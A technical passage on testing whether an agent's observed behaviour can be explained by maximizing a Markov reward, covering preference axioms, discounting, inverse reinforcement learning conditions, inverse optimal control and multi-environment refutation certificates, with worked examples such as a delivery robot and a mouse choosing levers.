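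| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any chance of a crash, however small |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of A and B shrinks the difference between them by a factor γ | The painter's taste, XOR, and the ranking LL, RR, then the rest |

Preferences satisfy the first four axioms exactly when they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function over trajectories. These axioms allow the painter's preferences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) observe in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that under these axioms alone, an agent may have to consult its entire past to decide what to do next.

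The temporal axiom removes that dependence. For every step t (an observation and an action), there must be a factor γ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B, the person is indifferent between

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise B
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise A

For instance, let γ be 1/2, and let t, A and B be worth 1, 4 and 2. Then t followed by A is worth 1 + 4/2 = 3, and t followed by B is worth 1 + 2/2 = 2. The first lottery is worth 2/3 · 3 + 1/3 · 2 = 8/3, and the second is worth 2/3 · 2 + 1/3 · 4, which is also 8/3.

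To derive a reward from the axiom, set the utility u of the empty trajectory to zero, and let r(t) be the utility of t on its own. If B is the empty trajectory, the indifference becomes

u(t followed by A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

This is a discounted return with a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues show that a preference satisfies the five axioms if and only if it comes from such a return. The preference also determines the reward up to its unit of measurement, whereas knowing only that "always deliver" was optimal left the observer free to choose four numbers. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the reward by sorting short trajectories and finding the probabilities at which the person is indifferent. The algorithm assumes that the axioms hold, so it doesn't test whether such a reward exists.

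An observer could detect violations of some axioms more easily than others. Independence is testable. Suppose the owner wants as many deliveries as possible, using at most one battery on average. Plan A delivers one parcel and uses one battery, while plan B delivers three and uses two. The owner prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot carries out the chosen plan or stays switched off. B then delivers 1.5 parcels and uses one battery on average, so it meets the limit and the owner prefers it to A under the same coin flip. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that maximizing one reward under a limit on another can violate independence.

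Continuity is much harder to test. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies agents for whom any chance of an unsafe outcome outweighs every other benefit. No single number can represent such preferences over all lotteries, so the paper uses lists of numbers, comparing later entries only when earlier ones tie. But an observer sees only finitely many comparisons, and a single reward with a large enough penalty for unsafe outcomes will match all of them.

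*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a single reward can only encode goals whose outcomes are all comparable, a condition called completeness. Violations are easy to miss in observed behavior because a person who has no view on how two outcomes compare still picks one when forced to choose, and the observer may record a preference that isn't there.

### The reply to the counterexamples

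Bowling and colleagues apply their axioms to both counterexamples from Abel and colleagues. The first is the set that accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in what it does in an unreachable state. Their reply relies on an assumption that links policies to trajectories: someone prefers one policy to another if, from some number of steps onward, they always prefer the distribution of trajectories it produces. The two policies produce identical distributions, so by this definition nobody can prefer one to the other.

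One reply to XOR is that it violates the temporal axiom. The explanation given for this covers only trajectories that begin with one of the two actions, which isn't quite enough. After a left turn, XOR requires right to be better than left at the dock, and a reward can easily satisfy that. The contradiction appears when we add the trajectories that begin with a right turn, after which left has to be better at the dock.

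Bowling and colleagues accept that no Markov reward realizes either example, and they say that they neither affirm nor refute the general claim that rewards can express all goals. They identify the condition that each example fails, but this doesn't settle whether a reasonable person must meet that condition. In the unreachable-state example, the condition is hard to reject, at least for someone who cares only about what happens. The exact link between policies and trajectories is more open to dispute. Abel and Ho call it natural but "just one choice", and Abel is an author of both earlier papers.

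The temporal axiom is more controversial. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend a closely related axiom, *memorylessness*, which requires that the past never change how someone compares possible futures. They argue that if the current state contains everything needed to predict the future, it should contain everything needed to compare futures. The painter is a counterexample to this reasoning. The color of the first shutter has no effect on what happens when the painter paints the second, but it affects how the two look together. The painter satisfies all four classical axioms, and wanting shutters to match is not irrational. Adding the first color to the state would solve the problem, but it would change the hypothesis the observer set out to test.

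Bowling and colleagues also discuss the well-known evidence that people violate the classical axioms. They respond that a person's goals are distinct from the person's behavior in pursuing them. This distinction may protect a theory of goals, but it doesn't help an observer who sees only behavior. If any inconsistent choice can count as a mistake in pursuing a consistent goal, the axioms don't rule out any behavior the observer might see.

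### A fixed discount factor

The theorem allows a different discount factor for each step, but the hypothesis in this report uses one factor for the whole environment. Shakerinava and colleagues show that requiring the same γ for every step in the temporal axiom gives the usual fixed discounting. This requirement is a substantial extra restriction, as we can see by counting the ways to rank the painter's four options without ties.

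| How the options get their values | Possible rankings of xx, xy, yx and yy |
|---|---|
| Markov reward, one discount factor between 0 and 1 | 2 of 24 |
| Markov reward, a separate discount factor for each action | 12 of 24 |
| A separate utility for each trajectory | 24 of 24 |

With one discount factor, the ranking must be xx, xy, yx, yy or the reverse. If red (x) earns 2 and blue (y) earns 1, with a discount factor of 0.1 after red and 0.9 after blue, the ranking becomes yx (2.8), xx (2.2), xy (2.1), yy (1.9). These preferences satisfy all five axioms, but no Markov reward with a fixed discount factor produces them.

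Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar conclusion earlier from seven axioms, and he separates two conditions that the temporal axiom combines. The first is *dynamic consistency*, which means that someone ranks their plans for the future the same way just before and just after taking an action. The second is that preferences depend only on the current state. The painter satisfies the first condition, because someone who plans to follow red with red still wants to do so once the first shutter is red, but violates the second.

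Pitis derives a reward and a discount factor that depend on the state and action. His discount factor can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less and less. His main example is an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back up. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50, and Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that include jumps. With a fixed discount factor of γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the high path and these four routes imply utilities of −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one, which reverses their order. Pitis proves that no fixed discount factor below 1 avoids the reversal, although the utilities satisfy all seven of his axioms.

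He also proves that this failure never appears in the agent's best policy. For any fixed γ below 1, some Markov reward makes the same policy optimal, with the same values. That reward comes from the earlier formula for rewards that rationalize a policy, with V(s) set to the utility of following the best policy from state s and the penalty set to the utility lost by taking another action first. An observer who sees only the route the agent takes along the cliff can therefore explain it with any fixed discount factor below 1. The explanation fails only when the observer also learns how the agent ranks the routes it would never take.

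## One environment: rewards of a restricted form

The indicator reward can explain any stationary deterministic policy because it has a separate number for every action in every state, so each number can be set to fit a single choice. Sometimes an observer has reason to believe that the reward has a simpler form, with fewer numbers to fit to the same choices. A single policy in a single environment may then be enough to refute the hypothesis that the agent maximizes a reward of that form.

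### Rewards on states alone

Suppose the reward depends on where the robot is but not on what it does there. The Q-value of an action is then R(s) plus the discounted value of what follows. Since R(s) is the same for every action in the state, the robot picks the action that leads to the most valuable next state.

Consider a warehouse with three gates and three loading bays, x, y and z. The first gate leads to x or y, the second to y or z, and the third to z or x. Every bay sends the robot back to a gate chosen at random. The robot enters x from the first gate, y from the second and z from the third. If each of these choices is strictly the best, then

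V(x) > V(y), V(y) > V(z) and V(z) > V(x)

No three numbers satisfy this, so no state reward strictly rationalizes the policy. The contradiction is the same as in the owner's cycle of preferences, but here the observer found it by watching the robot, without asking anyone for a ranking. A reward on states and actions can strictly rationalize the policy, because the indicator reward gives 1 for each of the three choices.

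There are eight ways to choose at the three gates. Six of them agree with some ranking of the bays, and a state reward can strictly rationalize each one, for example by assigning the bays rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in order of rank. The other two are the cycle above and its reverse. The robot can follow either cycle without losing reward if the three bays are equally valuable, so the cycles rule out only strict rationalization.

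The original corridor contains an even shorter cycle. A robot that follows "always deliver" leaves the junction for the dock when it could have returned to the junction, and leaves the dock for the junction when it could have stayed. The first choice requires V(dock) ≥ V(junction), and the second requires V(junction) ≥ V(dock). The two values must therefore be equal, which is possible only if the two rewards are equal, so constant rewards are the only state rewards that rationalize "always deliver".

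This wouldn't surprise the robot's owner, who pays for deliveries and not for the robot's presence at the dock. The observer has refuted the claim that the robot strictly prefers its policy because of *where* it takes the robot, but the robot may still be maximizing a reward on states and actions.

### Ng and Russell's condition

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave a general test in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which characterizes all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out their condition for state rewards. First relabel the actions in each state so that the policy always takes action a₁. The policy is optimal from every state exactly when, for every other action a,

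(P_a₁ − P_a) · (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ · R ⪰ 0

The parts of the formula are:

- R is the list of rewards, one for each state.
- P_a is a table of transition probabilities. Each row gives the chances of the next states after action a in one state.
- (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ is a table of expected discounted visits, where I is the identity matrix. The row for a state counts the visits to every state by an agent that starts there and follows the policy. Multiplying the table by R gives the value of each state.
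- P_a₁ − P_a compares the next states after the policy's action with those after the alternative.
- ⪰ 0 means that the result must be zero or more in every state.

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from the Bellman equation by canceling R(s) from the comparison between two actions, as above.

For "always deliver", a₁ is left in both states. At γ = 1/2, the table of visits is:

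| Starting from | Visits to the junction | Visits to the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Dock | 2/3 | 4/3 |

At the junction, going left leads to the dock and going right leads back to the junction, so subtracting the first row from the second gives the condition 2/3 · (R(dock) − R(junction)) ≥ 0. At the dock the subtraction is reversed, giving 2/3 · (R(junction) − R(dock)) ≥ 0. The two inequalities add up to 0 ≥ 0, which is true, but if both were strict, they would add up to 0 > 0, which is false. Equal weights on the two choices are therefore a refutation certificate against strict rationalizing.

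With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) of these inequalities. A state reward has only n unknowns, all of which may appear in every inequality, so it can fail to satisfy them all. A reward on states and actions has nk unknowns, and each inequality contains one that appears in no other, the reward for the rejected action. The observer can satisfy each inequality by making that reward low enough, which is why the indicator reward never fails.

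We can also see the condition geometrically, as Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do. They treat the coefficients of each inequality as a point. In the corridor, the points are (−2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −2/3). A reward defines a flat boundary through the origin, and it rationalizes the policy if no point is on the wrong side. Whether this is possible depends on where the origin lies relative to the solid that the points span:

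- If the origin is outside the solid, some reward strictly rationalizes the policy.
- If it is on the surface, some reward rationalizes the policy, but none does so strictly.
- If it is inside, Komanduru and Honorio conclude that no reward except zero works.

The last conclusion needs a correction, because any constant reward also works. An action only moves probability from some next states to others, so the coefficients of every inequality add up to zero. All the points therefore lie in a flat space with one dimension fewer than the number of states. If the origin is inside the solid as seen within that space, no *non-constant* reward works. This happens in the corridor, where the origin is halfway between the two points. The warehouse with three gates belongs to the middle case. The rewards at the gates can differ because the robot can't influence which gate comes next, but no rewards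 make the cycle strictly best.

An observer who has to estimate the transition probabilities from data can still trust the test if the origin is well inside or well outside the solid. If it is on the surface, the smallest error can change the answer, and Komanduru and Honorio point out that deciding this case would take infinitely many observations. For policies that a state reward strictly rationalizes, they prove how many observations are enough to find a reward that works under the true probabilities. The number grows roughly as n² · log(nk)/β², so it quadruples when β is halved, where β is the margin by which the tightest inequality holds when the absolute values of the rewards add up to 1.

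Finding a reward that satisfies the condition is not in itself evidence that the agent has one, because the zero reward always satisfies it. Ng and Russell's algorithm therefore looks for a reward under which the policy's actions beat the next-best ones by a wide margin, with a penalty for large rewards. Komanduru and Honorio instead require every inequality to hold by at least 1 and look for the smallest rewards that achieve this. Their version has a solution exactly when some state reward makes the policy strictly best from every state, so it also tests whether such a reward exists.

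The condition can be too strict, because it also applies to states that the agent never reaches. A robot that goes right everywhere in the corridor stays wherever it is. From the junction it prefers the junction to the dock, and from the dock it would prefer the dock to the junction, so under the condition these strict preferences contradict each other. But the robot starts at the junction and never reaches the dock. A state reward of 1 for the junction and 0 for the dock makes patrolling strictly better than any policy that leaves the junction.

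In other environments the condition doesn't constrain behavior. In the rerouted corridor, both exits from the junction lead to the dock, so the robot's turn there carries no information about a state reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. One state is worth 10 more than the others, but the agent behaves as it would if all states were worth the same. It also earns a bonus for acting unpredictably, so it chooses at random in both cases. Restricting the reward to states makes the hypothesis testable only if the agent's actions affect where it goes.

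### Non-dominated visit distributions

To deal with unreachable states, we can compare what policies do from the start state. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use the *visit distribution*, the expected discounted number of visits to each state. It is the occupancy added up over the actions in each state. The original corridor has three visit distributions:

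| Policy | Visits to the junction | Visits to the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Always patrol | 2 | 0 |
| Always deliver | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Go to the dock and wait there | 1 | 1 |

The middle row is 1/3 of the first plus 2/3 of the last. Whatever the rewards at the junction and the dock, the return from delivering lies between the returns from patrolling and waiting, so delivering cannot be the single best policy.

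Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution *non-dominated* if some state reward and some discount factor give it a strictly higher return than every other distribution. In their example of a dominated distribution, which has the same structure as the corridor, an agent can move back and forth between two states or stay in either. No reward makes it strictly best to alternate forever, although some rewards make it strictly best to go to one state and stay there.

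Their definition leaves the discount factor γ free, whereas our observer knows it. For a known discount factor, some state reward strictly rationalizes a policy exactly when the policy's visit distribution is not a weighted average of the other policies' visit distributions. A flat boundary then separates it from the others, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the policy's side, gives such a reward. No state reward strictly rationalizes "always deliver" at any discount factor, because its visit distribution is always a weighted average of the distributions for patrolling and waiting, with weight γ/(1 + γ) on patrolling and the rest on waiting.

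By contrast, the occupancies of state-action pairs form a solid with every deterministic policy at a corner. Adding up these occupancies over the actions in each state projects the solid, like casting its shadow. Some corners fall on the shadow's edge, but others fall inside it, where no state reward can single them out.

Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that every state reward has at least one non-dominated optimal visit distribution, so maximizing a state reward never requires dominated behavior. In the corridor, for any state reward, patrolling or waiting is at least as good as delivering. The thesis also shows that if a policy's visit distribution is strictly best from the start, it remains strictly best from every state the policy reaches. So an observer can refute strict rationalizing from a small part of the behavior. For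 example, if a robot ends up shuttling between two rooms and could have stayed in either, no state reward makes its policy strictly best, however large the rest of the building is.

### Quadratic costs

Control engineers often use a reward that can depend on the action but has a restricted form. They describe a controller as minimizing a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation from a target and the square of the control effort. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Kalman instead started from the control rule and asked whether any such penalty makes it optimal.

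The simplest case has one number x for the deviation and one number u for the control:

dx/dt = a·x + b·u, with u = −k·x

The constants a and b describe the system, and k is the *gain*, or how strongly the controller counteracts a given deviation. We set a = b = 1. Without control, the deviation grows at a rate proportional to its size, much as a pole balanced on a fingertip falls faster the further it leans. With control, dx/dt = (1 − k)·x, so any gain above 1 brings the deviation back to zero.

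The cost per unit of time is q·x² + r·u², where q is zero or more and r is positive. The reward is the negative of this cost, and there is no discounting. Let p·x² be the lowest total cost that the controller can achieve from x. The Bellman equation for continuous time then becomes

0 = min over u of [ q·x² + r·u² + 2p·x·(a·x + b·u) ]

The last term is the rate at which the remaining cost changes. The expression in brackets is smallest at u = −(b·p/r)·x, so the optimal gain is k = b·p/r. Substituting this into the equation and eliminating p gives

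q/r = k² − 2a·k/b

With a = b = 1, this is q/r = k·(k − 2). A gain of 3 is optimal if the weight on squared deviation is three times the weight on squared control. A gain of 1.5 stabilizes the system, but it would require a ratio of −0.75, so no cost function of the permitted form makes it optimal. The same is true of every gain between 1 and 2.

Adding up the deviation and the effort separately makes it easier to see what is wrong with these gains. Starting from x = 1, the deviation totals 1/(2(k − 1)) and the effort totals k²/(2(k − 1)).

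| Gain | Total squared deviation | Total squared control | Total cost if q = 3 and r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 3.17 |

A controller with a gain of 1.5 uses exactly as much effort as one with a gain of 3 and leaves four times as much deviation. It pushes more gently, but it has to push for longer because the deviation lasts longer. A gain of 2 uses less effort than 1.5 and leaves less deviation, so it has a lower total cost for any permitted q and r.

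This refutes more than the cycles did, because the observer no longer has to assume strict preferences. A cost of zero everywhere would make every gain optimal, but requiring a positive cost of effort (r > 0) rules it out. The restriction also makes successful explanations more informative. For example, a gain of 3 fixes the ratio of the two costs at exactly 3, so only their unit remains undetermined.

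Relaxing either of two restrictions would undo the refutation. If q can be negative, a ratio of −0.75 gives a gain of 1.5 the lowest cost of all rules that bring the deviation back to zero. If the cost can contain a product of x and u, the rule also minimizes (u + 1.5x)². This cost is zero when the controller follows the rule and positive otherwise, so it is an indicator reward in quadratic form. An observer who finds a pilot steering with a gain of 1.5 has learned that the pilot isn't minimizing a weighted sum of squared deviation and squared effort, but the pilot may be maximizing some other Markov reward.

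Kalman's general result uses the *return difference*. Imagine cutting the feedback loop, sending in a steady oscillation of size 1, and recording what comes back around the loop. The return difference is the signal that went in minus the signal that came back. Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal if and only if the absolute value of its return difference is at least 1 at all frequencies. In the simple case, the square of this value at frequency ω is

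(ω² + (b·k − a)²) / (ω² + a²)

In the example, a gain of 3 passes because the return difference is 2 for very slow oscillations and falls toward 1 for fast ones. A gain of 1.5 fails because the return difference is 0.5 for very slow oscillations. For positive a, b and k, the return difference is at least 1 whenever b·k is at least 2a, which agrees with the derivation from the Bellman equation.

Kalman saw the theorem as a link to the older view that feedback makes a system less sensitive to variations in its components. Feedback reduces the effect of such variations when the return difference is above 1 and magnifies it when the return difference is below 1. The observer can therefore test for optimality by disturbing the system at various frequencies and measuring the response, without first guessing the cost.

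### Concave rewards in growth theory

Economists who study growth usually assume a weaker restriction. In a simple growth model, the state is the current capital stock x, and the action is the stock y to carry into the next period. The reward R(x, y) is the benefit from what the economy consumes in between. They assume this reward is *concave*, meaning the average of two plans has a reward of at least the average of their rewards. Concavity expresses diminishing returns, since each additional unit of consumption or capital adds less than the one before.

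Boldrin and Montrucchio, in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths* (1986), prove that a concave reward alone does not prevent an agent's behavior from swinging erratically. For any twice differentiable policy, they construct a growth problem with a small enough discount factor in which that policy is optimal. The optimal policy can be chaotic, so that tiny differences in the starting stock lead to very different paths.

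We can build an example from the formula that earlier gave all the rewards that rationalize a policy. Let the stock lie between 0 and 1, and let the policy be y = 4x(1 − x), a standard example of chaos. Choose γ = 0.01 and set

V(x) = 200x − 16x² + 8x²(1 − x)²

R(x, y) = V(x) − 0.01 · V(y) − ½ · (y − 4x(1 − x))²

The last term is the penalty for departing from the policy. The sum R(x, y) + 0.01 · V(y) equals V(x) minus this penalty, so following the policy is the best choice, and V satisfies the Bellman equation.

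The reward must also be concave. The penalty alone is not, because the policy is curved. The term −16x² adds enough downward curvature to compensate, but it also enters through −0.01 · V(y), where it adds upward curvature. This second effect is small at γ = 0.01, and calculating the second derivatives confirms that the whole reward is concave. The upward curvature grows with the discount factor, so this construction fails when the discount factor is large enough. The term 200x only ensures that the reward rises with the current stock and falls with the amount carried forward, as in ordinary growth models.

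Kaushik Mitra's *On capital accumulation paths in a neoclassical stochastic growth model* extends Boldrin and Montrucchio's result to economies with random shocks to preferences or technology. Requiring the reward to be concave therefore doesn't rule out any smooth policy of this kind if the observer doesn't know the discount factor.

An observer who does know the discount factor can rule out some policies as optimal. Under the policy y = 4x(1 − x), the stock can cycle through three values, approximately 0.19, 0.61 and 0.95. Such a cycle can be optimal under a concave reward only if the discount factor is below about 0.38.

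We can derive this limit if the reward is smooth and strictly concave and the stocks are not at the edge of what is feasible. The *marginal value* of a stock is the value of a little extra capital, and it falls as the stock rises. For any two stocks in the cycle, let D be the difference between them times the difference between their marginal values.

1. A concave function never rises above its tangent plane. At the best choice, a little more investment costs as much today as its discounted value tomorrow, so the marginal values determine the slopes of this plane. We write down the tangent inequality at each of the two stocks, evaluated at the other, and add them. The rewards cancel, and what remains is that D for two stocks is at least γ times D for their successors.
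2. Call the stocks low, middle and high. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), √D for low and high is at least √D for low and middle plus √D for middle and high.
3. Each period, the cycle turns one pair of stocks into another, and after three periods it returns to the pair it started from. Let the value of √D for low and high be 1. By the first step, the pair that turns into low and high has a √D of at least √γ, and the pair before that has at least √γ · √γ = γ.
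4. The second step then requires 1 ≥ γ + √γ. This holds only if √γ is at most (√5 − 1)/2, so γ is at most about 0.382.

Tapan Mitra, and separately Kazuo Nishimura and Makoto Yano, published this limit in 1996. They also showed that the limit is exact. For every discount factor below it, some concave reward makes a three-period cycle optimal.

Cycles of two periods have no such limit. Two stock levels that alternate only have to satisfy D ≥ γ · D, which is true for every discount factor below 1. For any such discount factor, the same construction gives a concave reward that makes the policy y = 1 − x optimal, and under this policy the stock alternates between two levels forever.

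The limit rules out more when periods are shorter. Suppose a planner discounts the future by 5 percent a year, and the economy's capital stock repeats a cycle every three years. With one decision a year, the discount factor is 0.95, so no concave reward of this form can explain the cycle. For the discount factor to fall to 0.38, a period would have to last almost 19 years, and the whole cycle about 56. An observer who knows that the stock repeats every three periods, but not how heavily the planner discounts from one period to the next, can't rule out such a reward.

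## Several environments with one reward

An observer who can't justify restricting the form of the reward can change the environment instead. A reward on states and actions can explain any deterministic policy in a single environment, but the same reward may not be able to explain a different policy in each of several environments. The observer must assume that the transitions changed and the reward did not. Economists call this kind of assumption an *exclusion restriction*.

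### The test as a linear program

Suppose several environments have the same states and actions, and the observer knows the transition probabilities and the agent's deterministic stationary policy in each. Call the policy in environment e πₑ, and let Qₑ(s, a) be the value of taking action a once in state s and following πₑ afterwards. The linear program looks for rewards between −1 and 1 that make the margin ε as large as possible, with one inequality for every environment, state and alternative action:

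Qₑ(s, πₑ(s)) − Qₑ(s, a) ≥ ε

Once the policy and the transitions are fixed, each Q-value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the inequalities are linear. If the largest ε is positive, the solution gives one reward that makes every policy strictly best in its own environment, from every state. If it is zero, no such reward exists. It can't be negative, because a reward of zero everywhere gives ε = 0. The program stays small, with 100 inequalities in 30 unknowns for five environments with ten states and three actions.

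For rewards that depend on the state, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use Ng and Russell's condition to define the set of rewards that fit the behavior observed in each environment. The rewards that fit all the observations are those in every set. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) does the same for experts who may each fall short of the best return by up to a stated amount.

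Often the observer sees only what the agent does in the states it reaches. The values Vₑ(s) are then also unknown, with a separate set for each environment. Every action must satisfy Vₑ(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ · Σ Pₑ(s′ | s, a) · Vₑ(s′), with equality for the actions the agent took. For the strict test, the right side must be at least ε below Vₑ(s) for every other action in the states the agent reached. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar system for several imperfect demonstrators in one environment.

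### The refutation certificate

Each inequality compares two courses of action from the same state. The chosen course follows the policy throughout, and the rejected course takes another action once and then returns to the policy. The inequality means that the sum of rewards, each multiplied by its occupancy, is greater for the chosen course than for the rejected one.

Gordan's theorem, a standard result about linear inequalities, says that exactly one of the following is true:

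- Some reward makes every chosen course strictly better than the rejected one.
- Some non-negative weights, not all zero, make the weighted occupancies of the chosen courses equal to those of the rejected courses, for every state and action.

The weights in the second case are a refutation certificate, because equal occupancies have equal returns under any reward. Such a certificate exists whenever no reward works, by the same geometry as in Komanduru and Honorio's test. If no weighted average of the occupancy differences is zero, a flat boundary separates the differences from the origin, and the direction perpendicular to it is a reward that satisfies every inequality.

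Sometimes the observer knows that some choices were strict but has to allow for ties in the others. A version of Farkas's theorem covers this case. The certificate must give positive weight to at least one strict choice.

One environment with a deterministic policy never gives a certificate. Suppose the agent takes left in some state and rejects right. The course that deviates to right there contains that action exactly once, since the agent then returns to its policy, and no other course contains it. If this comparison had a positive weight, right would appear in the rejected total but not in the chosen total, so the totals could not be equal. The same argument applies to every rejected action, so all the weights must be zero. This agrees with the indicator reward.

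When the agent takes an action in one environment that it rejects in another, the totals can balance. So a refutation requires the agent to take different actions in the same state in different environments. If its policy is the same everywhere, it maximizes the indicator reward in every environment, because that reward doesn't depend on the transitions.

### Three boxes

A mouse in a box can pull lever a or lever b. Each lever opens a door to room x or room y, where the mouse stays forever with no more choices. Pulling a lever earns r(a) or r(b), and each later step earns r(x) or r(y), depending on the room. The discount factor is 0.9, so the rewards in a room add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 times the room's reward per step.

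The experimenter uses three boxes that differ only in where the levers lead. The mouse pulls b in box 1, b in box 2 and a in box 3.

| Box | Lever a opens | Lever b opens | Choice | What a strict preference requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | b | r(b) − r(a) + 9 · (r(y) − r(x)) > 0 |
| 2 | y | x | b | r(b) − r(a) + 9 · (r(x) − r(y)) > 0 |
| 3 | x | x | a | r(a) − r(b) > 0 |

Any two of these choices are easy to explain. A mouse that likes pulling b pulls it in boxes 1 and 2. A mouse that slightly prefers pulling a but greatly prefers room y pulls b in box 1 and a in box 3. If it greatly prefers room x instead of room y, it pulls b in box 2 and a in box 3.

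No reward satisfies all three conditions. The rooms are swapped between boxes 1 and 2, so adding the first two conditions cancels the room terms and leaves 2 · (r(b) − r(a)) > 0. Adding the third condition twice then gives 0 > 0. The certificate therefore has weights 1, 1 and 2, and we can check it from the occupancies.

| Box and weight | Course | Lever a | Lever b | Room x | Room y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
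| Box 1, weight 1 | Chosen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| | Rejected | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Box 2, weight 1 | Chosen | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| | Rejected | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Box 3, weight 2 | Chosen | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| | Rejected | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| *Weighted total* | *Chosen* | *2* | *2* | *27* | *9* |
| | *Rejected* | *2* | *2* | *27* | *9* |

A mouse that visits box 1 once, box 2 once and box 3 twice ends up with exactly the same lever pulls and the same time in each room as if it had pulled the other lever on every visit.

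A search for cycles would miss this. The mouse chose "b, then y" over "a, then x", "a, then x" over "b, then x" (box 3), and "b, then x" over "a, then y" (box 2). These choices rank the four outcomes without a cycle, so a utility function over whole histories can fit them with the values 4, 3, 2 and 1. A Markov reward cannot fit them because it must value each outcome as the sum of a value for the lever and a value for the room.

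The mouse may also be indifferent. If the two levers are worth the same and so are the two rooms, every choice is optimal. The choices fit the hypothesis only in this case, so evidence that one of the three was strictly better than its alternative is enough to refute it. Suppose the observer knows that pulling b in box 1 was worth at least δ more to the mouse than pulling a, and that no choice was worth less than its alternative by more than η. Under the hypothesis, the weighted gains in the three boxes must add up to zero, but they come to at least δ − η − 2η. The observer can still refute the hypothesis if δ is more than three times η.

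The refutation doesn't depend on exact transitions either. If lever b in box 3 opens room y five percent of the time, the weights change to 1.05, 0.95 and 2, and the totals still balance. With the original transitions, changing the discount factor to any other value between 0 and 1 in all three boxes leaves the weights at 1, 1 and 2.

### One task in several environments

Abel and colleagues ask the designer's version of the question. Alice doesn't know which environment Bob will be in, so she wants one reward that conveys her task in all of them. Abel and colleagues prove that an algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether such a reward exists for a finite list of environments with the same states and actions. The algorithm combines the constraints from each environment's linear program, using the same unknown rewards throughout.

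They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each environment separately but none that works in all of them. In their example, an agent moves from a start state to one of two rooms with equal probability. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent in its current room and action 2 takes it to the other one. In the second environment, the effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in the first room and action 2 in the second. In the first environment, these actions bring the agent to the first room and keep it there, so a reward of 1 for that room and −1 for the other works. In the second environment, the same actions bring the agent to the second room and keep it there, so the rewards must be reversed.

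The proof assumes that rewards depend only on the state. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for rewards that depend on both state and action. The example in the proof doesn't work for such rewards, because a reward of 1 for the two required actions and 0 for all others is suitable in both environments. Under the equal criterion, no set of acceptable policies can provide an example if the agent reaches every state whatever it does. If the set has a suitable reward in one environment, then the reward used to prove the optimal-action-set theorem, 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others, is suitable in all of them.

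An ordering of policies can be produced by some reward in each of two environments without any single reward producing it in both. Suppose the owner of the robot in the rerouted corridor wants it to turn the same way at the dock as at the junction, and so ranks LL above LR and RR above RL. With the returns from the earlier table, adding the two comparisons gives (a − b)/3 > 0, so turning left at the junction must earn more than turning right. The rewards a = 1 and d = 1/4, with zero for the rest, produce this ordering. If the builders swap the two actions at the dock, so that left waits there and right returns to the junction, the same comparisons add up to (b − a)/3 > 0. The rewards b = 1 and c = 1/4, again with zero for the rest, produce the ordering in this corridor, but no reward can satisfy both inequalities.

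### Choosing environments to learn the reward

Most research on several environments assumes that a shared reward exists and tries to find it with few observations. Amin and Singh give two reasons why this is hard. First, some rewards are equivalent in every environment. Multiplying all state rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them never changes what is optimal. Second, a particular environment may not distinguish rewards that would lead to different behavior elsewhere, and this is the only one of the two problems that observing more environments solves.

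Amin and Singh show how quickly an experimenter who can choose any transitions can work out each state's reward relative to the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. The state the agent likes less in each pair drops out, and the experimenter pairs up the rest in a new environment. With 100 states, seven environments are enough to find the best state, and seven more find the worst. At every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. By changing the odds from one environment to the next, the experimenter can narrow down where each state's reward lies between those two. Ten of these environments locate every remaining reward to within a thousandth of the difference between the best and the worst,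 for a total of 24 environments.

This is an efficient way to learn a reward, but the gambles do not test whether the agent has one. Each new gamble falls within the range that earlier choices have not ruled out, so some reward fits whichever option the agent takes. If the agent tossed a coin at each state in each round, the experimenter would still get precise rewards for the remaining states, but those rewards would not predict the agent's choices.

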